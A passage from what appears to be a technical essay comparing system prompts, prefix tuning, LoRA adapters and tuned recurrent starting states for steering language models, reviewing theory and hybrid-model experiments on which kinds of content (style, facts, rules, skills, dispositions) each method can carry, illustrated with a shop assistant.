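These equations describe one layer. The altered output can change which tokens attend to which in the next layer. But in the two-layer case that Petrov and colleagues analysed, each new term in the attention scores depends on only one token of the text. The term in which two tokens of the text interact keeps its original form, whereas full fine-tuning can change it.

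They then looked for consequences in very small Transformers that processed lists of digits. One model learned to sort digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but prefix tuning scored zero. Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportion (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) and performed one of them at random. A prefix made it perform a chosen task with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix produced 93 per cent accuracy on a task missing from the training data, sorting up and then adding one.

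Prefix tuning failed when the model had to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list. This requires matching each token with others like it, which none of the four tasks had required. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward blocks reached 92 per cent, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached zero, so parameter count doesn't explain the failure.

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy problems. A large language model has learned so many operations that perhaps few practical tasks need a new one. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what would count as new at this scale.

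The theory also limits the operations a prefix can add more than the information it can supply, so it predicts trouble with unfamiliar skills but gives no reason to expect it with unfamiliar facts. The system-prompt sentence "the telephone line closes at 18:00" is a prefix that gives the model a new fact, although Petrov and colleagues suggest that prefix tuning can't give a model new knowledge. The prefix stores the time in keys and values, and the model finds it there with attention patterns it already has. The trained caches that replaced long documents in *Cartridges* worked in the same way.

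### Universality, and its price

Later results seem to contradict the limits on prefixes. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) showed that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the Transformer needs a depth proportional to the sequence's length.

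The two sets of results are compatible because a universality theorem guarantees only that a suitable prefix exists for a suitable model. It doesn't guarantee that ordinary training produces such a model or that gradient descent would find the prefix. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether ordinary training produces the models that this whole line of work requires. Hsu and Lai's theorem needs no special weights, but its construction resembles a lookup table. The prompt stores sample points with their answers, and attention averages the answers of the points nearest to the query. A better approximation requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt or a wider network.

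A written prompt is more limited than a trained one because it must consist of tokens from a fixed list. If the list has $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign an output token to each input token, but a one-token prompt can select at most $V$ of them. A single trained vector can select any of them in a Transformer built for the purpose. In December 2025, the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* still described the case of discrete prompts as unexplored.

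*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since filled part of this gap. It proves that for some sets of questions, no Transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers just by changing a text prompt of manageable length. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The paper also finds that the number of examples needed before a prompt's success on them carries over to new ones grows in proportion to the prompt's length. If software had searched for a 2,000-token prompt that fitted the shop's sample replies, a few dozen samples would be weak evidence that the prompt worked in general.

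These theorems concern arbitrary tables of questions and answers. The shop's requirements are easy to put into words that a model that has learned English can use. A composer's melodic habits are much harder to describe, so a trained prefix or state has a clearer advantage there.

### How far the theory applies to recurrent states

The corresponding calculation for a recurrent layer is simple, because a starting state and the text make separate contributions to the memory. Let $G_t$ stand, as before, for what token $t$ does to the existing memory. If the inputs to the layer stay the same, its reading from memory becomes

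$$o'_t=o_t+S_0G_1G_2\cdots G_t\,q_t ,$$

where $o_t$ is what it would have been with a state of zeros.

Like a prefix, a tuned state can't change how, within the layer, the text's tokens write to memory or read what other tokens have written, because the text's contribution $o_t$ doesn't contain $S_0$. A state is otherwise more flexible. It takes nothing away from $o_t$, whereas a prefix takes some attention away from the text. The vector a state adds also depends on the query through a whole matrix, so different queries can produce quite different additions. At the first few tokens, $S_0$ works much like the extra weight matrix of a LoRA adapter, but its effect then fades.

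A tuned state should therefore be good at selecting among skills the model already has, but probably poor at creating a skill that requires tokens to interact in a new way. Repeating Petrov and colleagues' counting task on a small recurrent model, and comparing a tuned state, a prefix and an adapter, would test this directly.

*Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models* (Petrov, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompts can also make fully recurrent models approximate any function. But its construction puts the query before the prompt, because a prompt that came first would have to fit into a state of fixed size. A tuned state always comes before the query, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

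### Separating the state from the cache

Supporters of state tuning have offered little evidence about which kinds of content a tuned state can hold. RWKV's tutorial trains a state on texts full of emoji and shows the result in a screenshot, without measurements. It also says that tuned states can be used for alignment, but includes no test of this. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier claim that a tuned state only draws out what a model has already learned, but they didn't test this, since they didn't try to teach their music model anything its training lacked.

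Better evidence comes from an experiment on hybrid models that had read ordinary prompts. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, proceeded as follows:

1. The model reads a context, such as a small dictionary of made-up entries or the instruction "Answer only in French".
2. The software saves the attention cache and the recurrent state separately.
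3. The model reads a question with both memories in place, with only the state, or with only the cache.

The table gives the percentage of successful answers when one of the two memories is missing. With both, the same models scored 99 to 100% on looking up a dictionary entry, 92 to 97% on using the required language, and 69 to 99% on adopting a persona, such as a pirate or a samurai.

| Model | Look-up: state only | Look-up: cache only | Language: state only | Language: cache only | Persona: state only | Persona: cache only |
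|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 89 | 70 | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 63 | 8 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 0 | 99 | 72 | 1 | 94 | 8 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0 | 64 | 79 | 1 | 28 | 6 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0 | 99 | 61 | 5 | 25 | 29 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0 | 85 | 41 | 25 | 18 | 33 |

The models needed the cache to look up an exact dictionary entry, even when the dictionary was very short. Using the required language depended mainly on the state. Personas also depended mainly on the state in the Qwen and OLMo models, but the cache transferred them slightly better than the state in Falcon-H1-7B and much better in Falcon-H1-34B.

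Removing one memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, which could itself cause some of the failures, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from a second. Each context had its own dictionary and required language. Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the value from the first context in the language of the second in at least 99 per cent of cases. Falcon-H1-34B did so in about 71 per cent.

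A model could also identify the instruction without following it. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it was supposed to use, but did so in English. It answered in the right language when it had only the state.

The state does keep a trace of the subject. In another test, Qwen3.5-4B read a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "tired", and then had to say whether "sleep" had been on it. With only the state, it wrongly said yes for 87 per cent of related words that were not on the list, against 10 per cent of unrelated ones. With only the cache, it made neither mistake. If the shop saved only the recurrent state from its prompt, the assistant might retain that there is a telephone line with opening hours but lose the 18:00, which could lead it to guess when it is meant not to.

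Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers nevertheless play an important part in retrieval. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight entries and a question about one of them. An attention layer retrieved the answer, but the recurrent layers just before it prepared the query that determined which entry it retrieved. When they replaced those layers' output with their output from a prompt about a different entry, the model answered the other question in up to 99 per cent of cases. Replacing the layers' recurrent state also redirected the answer.

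This is consistent with the models' success at look-up when they had only the cache. In that condition, Afendulev and colleagues removed the recurrent layers' information about the dictionary, but the layers still processed the question and could form a query from it. A tuned state could therefore push queries towards the wrong entry and interfere with the use of facts that it doesn't contain. A shop that tunes a state for style should check that the assistant still retrieves the right prices from its catalogue.

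The experiment is limited evidence about tuned states for three reasons. First, its states came from reading text, whereas gradient descent searches for a state that produces the desired answers and might find one that stores a fact in a form reading never creates. Second, the persona scores depend on another language model's judgement, and the pirate and samurai personas are mostly matters of style. Third, all the models were hybrids, so training may have left exact recall to their attention layers, which do it better. Purely recurrent models have no attention layers, and Afendulev and colleagues cite studies in which such models recall at least part of what they have read. The evidence that states carry style but lose facts is therefore stronger for Qwen3.5 than for RWKV-7, the model family in which state tuning is most popular.

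A software fault could mislead anyone who repeats such work. Afendulev and colleagues report that most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored state only when the next text arrives one token at a time. If the text arrives in one piece, the software starts from zeros and gives no error message. In one model, the restored state had no effect at all on the output until they fixed this. A tuned state loaded the same way would seem useless, however good it was.

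### Facts

A purely recurrent model can hold a fact it has just read, so its state has enough capacity to contain the closing time, but nobody seems to have tested whether training can produce such a state. A direct test would train a separate state for each of many fictional shops, using replies about that shop's opening hours, and then ask for the hours in wordings missing from the training data. It should include both RWKV-7 and Qwen3.5, since the swap experiment suggests they may differ.

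In a hybrid model, the shop could tune a state for the formal style and keep the closing time in a one-line prompt, where the attention layers can look it up. The swap experiment gives some support for this combination, because a cache and a state from different sources worked together in most of the models.

*Doc-to-LoRA* showed that LoRA adapters can hold facts. Its distillation results and those in *Cartridges* suggest that the shop should train on many questions and answers that depend on the closing time, because repeating one sentence may teach the model little beyond completing that sentence.

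A model with an adapter may answer a question with a fact that belongs to a different question, as Derehag found with generated adapters. A customer could not recognise such an error, because the time or price would be one that the shop really uses.

Teaching facts this way could also work against the disposition. Each example rewards the model for stating a specific time or price that its weights gave it no grounds for, so it might learn to supply specifics even when it doesn't know them. The shop could test for this by asking the model, before and after training, for details that the training data never mentions, such as the hours of a branch that doesn't exist, and comparing how many answers it invents. Mixing in examples where the right reply is "I can't confirm that" should reduce the risk.

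A model can look up facts in a prompt exactly, and in small tests models rarely make mistakes. The four hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied found the right one of eight entries at least 99 per cent of the time. A fact in the context is also easier to combine with others. For example, the customer who writes at 17:40 needs to know that twenty minutes remain. With the prompt, the model can attend to both times as it works out the answer, whereas with an adapter it must first produce 18:00 from its weights.

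In comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues (2025) and Chan and colleagues (2022), models sometimes generalised worse from knowledge trained into the weights than from the same material in the context. Genewein and colleagues cite these results as a reason why prompting might sometimes beat weight training, despite prompting's theoretical limits. The prompt is clearly the better place for a single closing time, which may change next month. For a catalogue too long to fit in the context, an adapter may be worth using despite its errors, though the shop could also search the catalogue and put only the relevant lines in the prompt.

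### Rules and skills

"Answer only in French" is a simple rule, and in the swap experiment most hybrids could follow it from the recurrent state alone. The tax rule is harder because the model has to detect that a price has come up, find the rate and multiply. The evidence from hybrids suggests that a state could carry the tendency to include tax, but that the 20 per cent rate would have to come from the prompt.

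A written rule can include the condition for applying it, but a model that learns from examples has to infer that condition and may get it wrong. Tülu 3, for example, learned to deny true claims about inventions along with false ones. If every price in the shop's examples is for a kettle, a model with an adapter or a tuned state might learn to add tax only to kettles. Examples with other products, and with amounts that shouldn't include tax, such as a refund the customer has already received, would help rule out such mistakes.

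Changing the weights has its clearest theoretical advantage in teaching skills, because it can create new operations, while a prefix or a state can only select existing ones. In practice the advantage may be small, because large models already have most of the skills an ordinary business needs. Young's state improved programming after only ten examples, which is hard to explain unless it selected abilities the model already had. An operator would have more reason to use LoRA for a notation or type of calculation that is new to the model.

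### Dispositions

The shop wants its assistant to admit uncertainty when, and only when, it has no grounds for an answer. This involves both style, in the phrases the model uses to hedge, and a judgement about which questions it can answer. If the weights already separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't, the method only has to elicit the disposition, and nothing in the theory rules out doing that with a state. If they don't, a state is unlikely to supply the distinction, and a small adapter might not either.

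Training the weights has produced broad tendencies, both good and bad. LoRA gave models characters that held up under pressure, while narrow training on bad advice made other models misbehave on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's early context distillation transferred a general character from a prompt into the weights. None of these experiments measured the tendency the shop wants. The closest was the "accountable professional", which was trained by updating all the weights.

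For tuned states, the nearest evidence is the persona result, and it came from states that models produced by reading. A state that makes a model talk like a cautious person may not make it cautious about the right things. A test would have to include questions that the model can answer as well as questions that it can't, on subjects missing from the training data. The useful measure is the difference

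$$D=P(\text{admits uncertainty}\mid\text{no grounds})-P(\text{admits uncertainty}\mid\text{good grounds}).$$

An assistant that hedges on 80 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second has $D=0.7$. One that hedges on 80 and 75 per cent has $D=0.05$ and has learned little more than a style. The untuned model needs the same test, because only an increase in $D$ would show that the state had transferred the disposition.

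In the table below, "shown" means an experiment measured the effect, "claimed" means supporters assert it without a measurement, and "untested" means no experiment described so far measured it.

| Content | System prompt | LoRA adapter | Tuned starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Shown | Shown, for trained characters | Shown for melodies; claimed for text |
| Disposition | Shown for a general character; weak under pressure | Shown for broad tendencies; untested for admitting uncertainty | Claimed, as a use in alignment; untested for admitting uncertainty |
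| Skill | Shown for skills the model already has | Shown, including a new skill in a toy model | Shown for programming; untested for new skills |
| Rule | Shown, with failures when instructions conflict | Untested for conditional rules like the shop's | Untested; a state left by reading carried a language rule |
| Fact | Shown | Shown, with some loss of accuracy | Untested; in hybrids, states left by reading failed at exact recall |
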